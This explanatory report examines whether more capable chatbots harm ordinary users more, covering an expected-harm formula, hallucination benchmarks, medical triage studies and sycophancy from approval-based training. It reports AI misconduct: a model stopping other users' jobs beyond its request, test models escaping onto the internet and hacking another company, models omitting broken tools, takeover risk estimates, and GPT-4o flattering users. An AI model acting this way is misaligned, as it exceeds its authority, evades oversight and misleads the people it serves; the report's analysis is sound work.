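# Does More Capable AI Put Ordinary Chatbot Users in More Danger?

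## The claim that stronger AI is more dangerous, and how to test it

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini answers messages using a large language model, a program that learned to produce language from a very large amount of text and was then trained further to make its answers useful. People ask chatbots for help with homework, medical symptoms, contracts and marriages. At the start of 2026, at least 700 million people were using the leading AI systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). New models come out every few months, most of them more capable than the last, and many people assume that they are also more dangerous to users.

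The assumption comes in three strengths, and arguments about it often slide from one to another:

- *Necessarily*: any gain in what a model can do makes it more dangerous.
- *Usually*: there are exceptions, but of two models the stronger will more often be the more dangerous.
- *Only at the worst*: a stronger model may do less harm on an ordinary day, yet the worst thing that could happen with it is worse.

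Someone with a question about a rash would have a reason to pick the weaker chatbot only if the "necessarily" or "usually" claim were true. The worst-case claim is mostly about events that would harm people whether or not they use chatbots.

Economists sometimes assume in their models that more capable AI is more dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models the run-up to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In this model, a more capable system is more likely to have aims its makers never intended and is harder to control, "so the danger rises with capability". The danger being modeled is catastrophe. But safety research in the model also builds knowledge that lowers the danger at every later level of capability, so the overall danger can rise or fall.

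### The argument for the claim

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has given the best statement of the claim that stronger AI is more dangerous. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), its report on testing the model, Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had released on essentially every dimension it could measure. An aligned model behaves as its developers intend. But Anthropic also judged that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

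Anthropic compared two mountain guides to explain how a more careful model could also be more dangerous. A seasoned guide is more careful than a novice, but clients hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs and follow them to more remote places, and the added danger can outweigh the added care. Likewise, a stronger model does more damage when it goes wrong, and it often works in ways a casual observer cannot follow. Because it is usually reliable, people also give it more freedom and access, and watch it less.

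When a researcher asked an early version of Mythos Preview to stop one evaluation job, it also stopped every other user's similar jobs, despite specific warnings to be careful. Yet in tests that isolated the model's tendencies, all versions looked less risky than recent models such as Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the extra risk to the model's greater capability and the new uses that came with it. This explanation is convincing, but the evidence for applying it to chatbot users is thin. The few dozen significant incidents Anthropic saw occurred in testing or among staff who had given the model access to computers and networks, and Anthropic ranked overall risk by judgement rather than by a rate of harm.

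Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* also lists wider use and greater access, and adds two mechanisms that concern catastrophe. Stronger models are more likely to work against their developers undetected, and they would be better at gaining power if they did. The essay's guess is that if developers took no special precautions, AI that triples the speed of AI research would carry a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of an AI takeover. The guess rises to 25% for AI that can do all of that research without people.

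The argument that stronger AI is more dangerous has three parts: a stronger system can do more damage, people trust it with more, and more people use it. The potential for more damage matters mainly for catastrophes, because a wrong answer about a rash is no worse when the same model can also break into a computer network. It matters more to ordinary users once a chatbot can act on their accounts. Greater trust affects ordinary users directly, because someone who double-checked a clumsy chatbot may stop checking a fluent one. Wider use raises the number of people harmed but doesn't change each user's chance of harm.

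Much of the official concern is about catastrophic risks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) summarises a California law, SB 53, as counting a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The harm to a user who puts off a hospital visit on a chatbot's advice is far below that threshold.

### Six terms

One everyday case can illustrate all the terms the argument needs. Someone with a sore back asks a chatbot about ibuprofen, a painkiller that can cause dangerous bleeding in people who take the blood thinner warfarin.

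| Term | Meaning | In the ibuprofen case |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What a model is able to do when someone makes it try | In a pharmacology test, the model correctly names the bleeding risk |
| Propensity | What a model tends to do in ordinary use | When users ask only for a dose, the model brings up blood thinners nine times in ten, or one time in ten |
| Safeguard | Anything that lowers the chance of harm | A filter spots a question about doses and adds advice to ask a pharmacist |
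| Exposure | How many people meet the hazard, how often and for how long | Two million people ask about painkillers in a month |
| Vulnerability | Features of a user or situation that make harm more likely from the same response | The user takes warfarin, is 80 and lives alone |
| Harm | Injury or loss that a person actually suffers | The user has a stomach bleed |

Capability and propensity are easy to confuse because a model must be able to do something before it can tend to do it, but training can change a propensity without changing capability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measured four propensities separately from capability, including risk aversion and the tendency to give opinions outside one's knowledge. Systems with similar capabilities performed differently, in predictable ways, because their propensities differed. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research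 into whether AI systems scheme, accepts that a harmful capability creates some risk even without the matching propensity, but describes that risk as of "a different order", since people can tell a compliant model what to do. A chatbot that could write a manipulative letter on request is less of a worry for its users than one that manipulates people who ask it for a recipe.

Researchers define "vulnerability" differently. The 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) rated AI users and affected members of the public as the most vulnerable groups, but the survey defined vulnerability as both exposure and sensitivity. A high rating could therefore mean that users are often exposed to AI or that they are easily harmed by it. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) separates exposure from vulnerability, which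 is necessary for calculating risk.

Harm also needs a careful definition. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* separates actual harms, which it calls incidents, from potential harms, which it calls hazards. Bad advice that a chatbot gives to a tester is a hazard, because nobody has acted on it.

### Expected harm as a product

Risk, in the EU's AI Act, is the probability of harm combined with its severity, a definition that *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) quotes and that *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) also finds in the guide behind many international safety standards. For chatbots, the probability breaks down into steps:

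Expected harm = users × share in a risky situation × chance of a bad response × chance that safeguards miss it × chance that harm follows × severity

"Expected" means the average if the same period could be repeated many times. The formula resembles a shorter one in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), where risk is hazard × exposure × vulnerability. A driver can lower the hazard by slowing down, the exposure by choosing safer roads, and the vulnerability by wearing a seatbelt.

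Capability affects harm only by changing the six factors, and it can raise some while lowering others. Jackson and colleagues make the general point that "model capabilities should be viewed as risk sources, not risks in themselves."

This example applies the arithmetic to two invented models over one year. It treats every harm as equally severe, so severity is 1 and the result is the number of people harmed.

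| | Model A | Model B, more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 1 billion |
| Users in a risky situation | 0.1%: 100,000 | 0.1%: 1 million |
| Bad responses | 20%: 20,000 | 4%: 40,000 |
| Bad responses that safeguards miss | 50%: 10,000 | 25%: 10,000 |
| People harmed | 1%: 100 | 1%: 100 |
| Per-user risk | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |

Per-user risk is the chance that one user comes to harm over a stated period. Total harm is the sum over all users. Model B's per-user risk is ten times lower and its total harm is the same, because it has ten times as many users. A person choosing between the two should take Model B. A health ministry counting casualties would see no improvement, and with 2 billion users on Model B it would see 200 people harmed and might well conclude that chatbots were getting worse. (To know how many of those people would have come to harm anyway, the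 ministry would also need a base rate, the frequency of the same outcome among comparable people regardless of chatbot use.)

Reports about AI harm often give a total but no rate. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) states that AI safety incidents now affect millions of users globally. That total matters for governments, but nobody can calculate the risk per user without knowing how many people used the systems and how badly the incidents hurt them. Scale is still a real concern. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) compares one bad driver with a fleet of autonomous vehicles that all make the same unsafe choice. A flaw in a popular chatbot is like the fleet's, because it can recur in every conversation that triggers it.

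The table can also represent the mountain guide example. If people trusted Model B so much more that 1% of its users, rather than 0.1%, brought it a risky problem, it would harm 1,000 people. That is 1 in 1 million users, the same rate as Model A, so Model B's better behaviour and safeguards would no longer reduce the average user's risk. Any further rise in trust would make Model B more dangerous than Model A for the average user, though it would still be safer for a user with any given problem.

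### Where the product misleads

The product is exact only if each factor is a rate among the people who have reached that step, so the final 1% has to be the share harmed among users who received a bad response that got past the safeguards. Investigators seldom have such figures, so they multiply a failure rate from one test, a filter's miss rate from another and a rate of harm from somewhere else.

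The error from multiplying averages can be large. Suppose half of Model A's 20,000 bad responses go to fragile users and half to sturdy ones. A bad response that gets past the safeguards harms 1.9% of the fragile users and 0.1% of the sturdy ones, so the average is still 1%. Suppose also that the safeguards miss 90% of the bad responses to fragile users, whose trouble shows only over a long conversation, and 10% of those to sturdy users. The average miss rate is still 50%. Multiplying the averages gives 100 people harmed, as before, but the true number is 172. If the two miss rates were swapped, it would be 28. In the first case, a rival model that harmed 130 people would look more dangerous than Model A even though it was safer.

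Cox (2008) raised this objection to a formula for terrorism risk, threat × vulnerability × consequence. *Definition of Risk*, a lesson from the US emergency management agency (FEMA), describes the formula as widely used. Brown and Cox (2011) added in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that correlations among the terms "can reverse the rankings provided by the formula". AI risk models have the same problem. Most treat their factors as independent, an assumption that Jackson and colleagues call "rarely justified". The number of pairs that might be related also grows quickly as factors are added. Five factors make ten pairs, the six here make fifteen, and ten make forty-five.

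With chatbots, the dependence is hard to avoid because a gain in capability changes several factors at once. A better model attracts more users, who ask it harder questions and check its answers less. The table entries that stay the same from Model A to Model B are therefore the least realistic.

### What would refute each version

A single counterexample, even a small one, can refute a claim that something *must* happen. Brown and Cox defended this point against a critic who objected to their toy examples. Model B shows that the arithmetic does not force per-user risk to rise with capability. To refute the claim that this risk necessarily rises in real products, it would be enough to find one real model that harms a smaller share of comparable users than a less capable model does. Mythos Preview is not a clean case, since its propensities improved while Anthropic judged its overall risk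 to be higher. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) at least shows that capability alone does not determine safety. Its two most capable models were both versions of Qwen3-235B, but one was robustly safe and the other's safety broke down under pressure.

Even with the qualifier "other things being equal", the claim that more capable AI is necessarily more dangerous holds better for misuse than for accidents. *Safetywashing* (2024) says that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents but could do more harm in malicious hands. Greater capability therefore reduces some risks even when everything else is fixed. Some people who fear the worst outcomes also don't think they are inevitable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for slowing AI development, but he rejects the idea of a fixed probability of disaster and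 holds that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it".

A single exception can't refute the claim that stronger AI is usually more dangerous. Refuting it would take many models from several developers, chosen before anyone has seen the results, with danger staying flat or falling as capability rises. The benchmarks so far lean that way. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) scored 15 models on scenarios about human rights in people's daily lives. The most capable, GPT-6.1 Sol, was barely safer than Kimi K2.6, whose capability score was 1.06 points lower. *PropensityBench* (2025), which put models under pressure and gave them dangerous tools, found capability "largely decoupled" from safety. In *SafeRBench* (2025), larger models generally did better on safety. None of the three found that danger rises with capability, though they differ on whether it falls. All three score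 what models do in tests, so they give evidence about the chance of a bad response but not about the other five factors.

Average harm across conversations cannot refute the worst-case claim, because the worst possible harm could grow even if a billion conversations were harmless. The absence of a catastrophe so far cannot refute it either. Jackson and colleagues point out that the catastrophes their field tries to model have not happened, so there is nothing to check the risk models against. A refutation would have to show that, for each serious route to disaster, something other than the AI's ability still prevents it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, gives examples of such obstacles. Someone who learns from a model how to enrich uranium still needs centrifuges, and someone who uses one to write propaganda still needs an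 audience.

The worst-case claim holds at least for hacking, which has fewer such barriers. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal test had escaped onto the internet and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that more capable but equally misaligned models could have caused a catastrophe.

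## Accuracy, and whether users benefit from it

The simplest way for a chatbot to harm someone is to give a wrong answer that the person acts on. A more capable model knows more, so it should give fewer wrong answers, which lowers the chance of a bad response in the formula for expected harm. If people use it as they used the old one, fewer of them should come to harm.

Two things can weaken this effect. A model that has learned to guess will state its remaining errors as confidently as its correct answers. And people who find that a chatbot is usually right may stop checking it and so miss a larger share of its errors.

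### Why models guess

Suppose a model is 20% sure of the year of a court ruling. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, a guess scores 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" scores none. Guessing is the better strategy however unsure the model is. Developers train models with rewards that work like test scores, so a model rewarded only for right answers learns to guess. If the test also subtracts a point for each wrong answer, the same guess scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, and the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure.

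*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a test with such a penalty and has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. A model's net score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, and declining to answer doesn't change the score. When the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0, so they were wrong almost as often as they were right. Artificial Analysis listed a best score of 33 in April 2026 and 44 in September. By December, the best score on *AA-Omniscience v1.1* was 67, even though this version left out questions that had become too easy.

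A model's percentage wrong is its percentage right minus its net score. The table shows this subtraction for the most accurate model at each of the three dates in 2026.

| Most accurate model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Wrong answers as a share of all questions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
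| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

Wrong answers fell by two thirds in eight months, mostly because the models got more questions right. The rate in the last column, which Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate, fell more slowly. When Claude Fable 5.2 doesn't give the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more often than it declines to answer.

A model's tendency to guess does not closely follow its capability. In December, two of Google's Gemini 4 models had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, but the next lowest was 8%, for a tiny model, LFM3-1.7B. In September, another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that has little knowledge and declines to guess will rarely mislead users or help them.

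Developers can also make models less likely to leave out problems they run into. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model needs to search the web but the search tool is broken. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the broken tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

### Error rates from one model to the next

Newer models usually make fewer factual errors, with exceptions. According to AIgazine's summary of OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, 7.3% of GPT-5's answers contained at least one major error on prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. The share rose by about a fifth, to 8.8%, for GPT-5.1 and then fell to 5.8% for GPT-5.2.

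When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it published a hallucination rate of 4.2%, against 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures come from a different test, so they do not mean that Sol was worse than GPT-5.2. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI changed the figures to 2% and 9.4% within hours and later changed them back. OpenAI said that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, which is about the size of Astra's whole error rate. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained to Forlini that the system card did not give the number of test questions. Both pairs of figures show a large improvement, about threefold in the first and nearly fivefold in the second, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

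OpenAI also reran conversations in which users of its earlier models had reported factual errors. Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol. This comparison probably favors new models, because OpenAI picked conversations in which older models had failed.

Health advice has improved less clearly than factual recall. OpenAI's HealthBench grades answers in 5,000 health conversations against criteria that physicians wrote. GPT-5.5 scored 56.5, GPT-5.6 Sol 57.0 and GPT-6 Astra 58.3. On a version covering clinicians' own use of AI, the same models scored 51.8, 60.5 and 64.7. OpenAI believes the original test is close to the limit of what it can measure, so it may be failing to detect further improvement.

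Deciding how urgently someone needs care is a different skill from knowing medical facts. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 cases, ten times each, with a choice between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care. The best model, o1-mini, got 78% right, and newer models were no better overall. When a model gave different answers to the same case, taking the least urgent one raised accuracy by 4 percentage points, which suggests the models tended to be too cautious.

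### When users stop checking

An error can mislead a user only if the user fails to catch it. According to OpenAI's published rates, GPT-5.6 Sol gets 12.2 of every 100 answers wrong, and GPT-6 Astra gets 4.2 wrong. If users caught half of Sol's errors, 6.1 answers in 100 would mislead them. If the same users moved to Astra and stopped checking altogether, 4.2 in 100 would mislead them, so they would still be better off.

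The better model would leave them worse off only if they had been catching more than about two thirds of Sol's errors and then caught almost none of Astra's. Overreliance is therefore most dangerous for users who used to check answers well. A programmer who runs every piece of code before using it would, by becoming careless, miss many errors that testing would have caught. Someone who could never tell a good diagnosis from a bad one was catching few errors anyway, so they get almost the full benefit of the lower error rate.

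This calculation covers a fixed set of questions. If trust also leads people to ask about riskier problems, the gain shrinks further, as in the mountain guide example.

### What reached the user in a medical trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomized trial with 1,298 UK adults to measure what people do with a chatbot's medical knowledge. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

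Each participant played the patient in one or two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches and their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

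When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies a rate of at most about 48%.

| A relevant condition appeared in... | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
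|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer when it had the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model's chat with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

Some of the loss happened because users left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message contained only part of the information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or in response to a question from the model. Several users mainly asked narrow questions, such as whether stress might be the cause, which limited the model's suggestions.

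The models also made errors of their own. Two users described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

The larger loss came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. Chatbots mentioned one in about two thirds of chats, but only about a third of participants' final answers included one. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per chat, of which 34.0% were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were right, only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

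These participants caught few of the chatbots' errors, so they had little vigilance to lose. They would have found more of the relevant conditions by trusting the chatbot more. If they had copied down every condition it mentioned, they would have included a relevant one about twice as often, along with more wrong ones. Experts can also trust AI too little. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and worse than the AI alone.

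The gap between 95% and 34% is for naming conditions, but a patient's safety depends more on the choice between waiting and going to hospital, where the gap was smaller. The models alone chose the best course of action in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well as the chatbot users, so the chatbots neither helped nor hurt on this measure. Every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. Even a participant who was as accurate as the models alone would have chosen wrongly more than 40% of the time.

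The participants were also acting. They were paid £2.25 and worked from a written description of someone else's symptoms, without the pain or fear. A frightened person with a real headache might describe it better or worse.

The trial ran from August to October 2024, so its models are several generations old. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but thought it unclear whether users would benefit. They might, because a model that asks good questions can make up for a user's poor description. In August 2026, Pu, Chang and colleagues (*Challenges of Auditing*, 2026) put real patients' questions to ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for health questions. It asked for more information in 91% of its answers. But the bigger problem in the trial was that users dropped correct suggestions, and questions from the chatbot do not prevent that.

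Tests without people are a poor way to find out whether users benefit from a model's accuracy. Bean and colleagues reran their experiment with simulated users, which are models told to play the patient. The simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants, and their scores on each scenario did not predict how well people did on it. Medical exam questions were also a poor guide. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a scenario's conditions while fewer than 20% of its human users got the scenario right.

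### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Within days, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well it judged the urgency of medical cases (triage). The researchers wrote 60 cases and ran each in 16 versions, varying the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether something such as insurance made care hard to get. For each of the 960 prompts, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

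ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%). Advice less urgent than the case requires is called under-triage. ChatGPT Health also made the opposite error, recommending a doctor in 64.8% of responses to cases that patients could safely monitor at home, though it never recommended the emergency department for these cases.

The 64 emergency responses covered only two emergencies, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. ChatGPT Health detected the patient's rising carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but gave it little weight because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

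The supplementary tables to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* add four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis. ChatGPT Health missed none of them in 128 responses. Across all six emergencies, the under-triage rate is 33 in 192, or 17%. The rate depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose, so neither 52% nor 17% is a good estimate for emergencies in general.

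Two other findings do not depend on the emergency rate. In borderline cases, reassurance from friends or family increased how often ChatGPT Health changed its recommendation, from 3.3% of responses to 13.3%. A banner offering crisis help appeared in only 4 of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts.

The main objection to the study was the form of its questions. The prompt required ChatGPT Health to choose one letter from A to D, to use only the information in the message, and to answer even if it would normally ask a question first. OpenAI told Pulse, a British publication for doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product.

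In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the objection on other models. They began with 17 cases of their own and five models. Accuracy was 63.6% with the exam-style prompt and 70.1% when the messages sounded like a patient's and the models could answer freely, a gain of 6.4 points before rounding. On the asthma case, the format made a large difference to three of the models. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from none to all 25.

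A closer replication did not reproduce the 6.4-point gain. The team then had a physician check that patient-style versions of the 60 original cases kept the same facts, and tested six models on the cases in four formats.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 cases | Under-triage in the emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
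| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style | One letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time, patient-style messages with free answers did slightly worse than the original prompt, and requiring the model to answer with a letter helped. Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew their earlier claim that natural conversation generally "rescues" triage, which had appeared in a previous version of their paper. They still find that the format can change the measured rate of missed emergencies threefold.

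The advice was also better than the 50% figure suggests. None of the free-text answers told an emergency patient to stay at home or wait for weeks. For symptoms of ketoacidosis, for example, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, seeing a clinician that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The AI graders, which had to reduce each answer to one letter, often classified this advice as "24 to 48 hours".

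A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers without seeing the graders' labels rated 20 of 23 as safe. The physician also disagreed that the asthma case was necessarily an emergency, so part of the dispute is between doctors. But a conditional plan is safe only if the patient carries it out correctly, and participants in Bean and colleagues' trial often failed to use correct information on their screens.

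Ramaswamy and colleagues showed that, for two kinds of emergency, a product on the market repeatedly recommended slower care than guidelines do. This finding is useful, but it is little evidence of how often users with emergencies get bad advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed that the headline rate depends on the test format. They could not show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because they tested other models through the developer interface. Pu and colleagues found that answers from ChatGPT and from that interface named similar levels of care but differed in how often they asked for more information. The replication by Fraile Navarro and colleagues also could not separate a change in the advice from a change in how the graders scored it, because the models generated a new answer for each format.

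Model capability may explain some of the difference between the two studies' results. ChatGPT Health ran on GPT-5 mini, a small model, according to Ramaswamy and colleagues' log, while the replication used stronger models. When given the basic version of the four emergency cases in the original wording, ChatGPT Health missed the emergency in 1 of its 4 answers, and the stronger models missed it in 8 of 48. This is consistent with stronger models being safer, but four answers from ChatGPT Health are far too few to establish it.

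### Psychiatric emergencies

Doctors have no blood test for how much danger a suicidal or psychotic person is in, so psychiatric triage depends more on judgment. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested models from eight companies on 112 cases, from routine to emergency. The models under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency trials, or 5.5%, but in all 23 they still advised an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%, because the same cases recurred across models.

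The models achieved this low rate partly by being cautious about everyone. In 763 of their 786 errors, they recommended more urgent care than the case needed. The chatbots that missed the fewest emergencies also tended to exaggerate urgency the most. A low miss rate alone doesn't show good judgment, because a chatbot that sent every user to hospital would never miss an emergency. Needless visits also have drawbacks, and users may learn to ignore a chatbot that often exaggerates urgency.

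The models' confidence ratings did not help identify their errors. Of the ratings Weilnhammer and colleagues collected from the models, 95.6% were "high", including those for all 23 missed emergencies.

The test included an older and a newer model from each of four families. If capability reliably improved triage, all the changes in both columns would be positive.

| Older and newer model | Change in overall accuracy (points) | Change in emergencies recognized (points) |
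|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.6 | −5.4 | +7.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro | +25.0 | −3.6 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 | −2.7 | 0.0 |
| Grok-3 and Grok-4 | +6.8 | +4.2 |

There is no clear trend in either direction. Each model was tested on 28 emergencies, so Claude's gain of 7.1 points is two cases and Gemini's loss is one. The models were similarly good at ranking the cases by urgency. Their accuracy differed mainly because they set different thresholds between urgency levels, and developers could correct a badly placed threshold without making the model more knowledgeable.

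Like the ChatGPT Health studies, this test made the models' task unusually easy. Each message contained every fact needed for the decision, and half were longer than 564 words. Few people in a crisis write such long, complete messages. The 5.5% is therefore the rate when the models have complete information. The rate for people who leave things out could be higher, or lower if the chatbot asks the right questions.

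Other tests of recent chatbots have found higher rates of under-triage, meaning advice that is not urgent enough. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* used questions about breathing problems and found that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. *Large language models for late-life depression* found rates across all cases of 10.0% for ChatGPT, 15.6% for Gemini and 22.2% for the Chinese chatbot Doubao. In both tests, a user's choice of chatbot could more than double the risk of under-triage.

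The effect on patients also depends on whether they follow the advice. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2%. None of the studies it reviewed reported a serious injury or death caused by AI triage. In one study, 53% of the patients the tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours.

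## How chatbots influence their users

A chatbot can get every fact right and still leave someone worse off by encouraging a bad decision or strengthening a false belief. A more capable model might do both more effectively, but people have also responded strongly to machines with almost no capability.

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA had no knowledge of its users' problems, but searched each message for keywords and turned the user's own words into a question. If a user mentioned their mother, it might ask to hear more about the family. Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. He concluded that a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". *Lost in Delusion*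 (Aquilina, Nihalani et al., 2026) cites his work as early evidence that pattern-matching alone can make people trust a program as if it were a person.

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported the suicide of a man who had spent six weeks discussing his fears about the climate with a chatbot on the companion app Chai. His widow believed he would still be alive without the chatbot. Chai had built it on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), which was far weaker than GPT-4, released by OpenAI the same month. One of Chai's founders told the news site *Vice* that the company had tuned the model to be more emotional, fun and engaging. The man was already deeply anxious, and nobody can know what would have happened without the chatbot, but if it did contribute to his death, it did so even though the model was not very capable.

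### How training on approval produces flattery

Most developers tune their chatbots partly on people's approval, and this can make a model sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters users at the expense of truth or their interests. The training works in four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same message.
2. People pick the answer they prefer, or users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
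3. A second program, called a reward model, learns from these choices to predict how much people will like a new answer.
4. The developer adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher with the reward model, and repeats the process many times.

None of these steps checks whether users were right to approve. Suppose users describe a business plan with a serious flaw. If 60% of them give a thumbs-up to praise and 50% to an answer that points out the flaw, the reward model will score praise higher. Even though half the users liked the honest answer, training then pushes the chatbot toward praise and can turn a slight preference among users into a strong tendency in the model.

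OpenAI accidentally produced the best-known example of a sycophantic chatbot when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward. This weakened the main reward signal, which OpenAI said had been "holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). The clicks may not have been the only cause. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) highlighted OpenAI's admission that several changes, including changes to memory and data freshness, had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together.

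*The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that some human testers felt the model was slightly "off" before its launch. OpenAI's standard tests missed the problem, however, and users liked the model in trial comparisons, so the company launched it. Users' approval had distorted the training, and OpenAI then took that approval as evidence that the training had worked. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

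The GPT-4o episode shows the difference between propensity and capability unusually clearly. Users complained about a change in how the model treated them, and OpenAI traced that change to its training signals, not to an increase in the model's abilities.

### What flattery does to people's judgment

GPT-4o flattered users before the update too, and so did its competitors. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

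Some of the supporting figures sound worse than they are. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that all of these posters had, and the models sided with them 51% of the time. But Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, explain that the models had to choose between two verdicts, so random answers would have sided with the posters about as often. In another test, models endorsed 47% of 6,560 statements about harmful, dishonest or irresponsible acts. That percentage counts only answers that clearly approved or disapproved, which were about a fifth of the total for the median model. Other ways of counting still showed models endorsing users' actions much more than people do.

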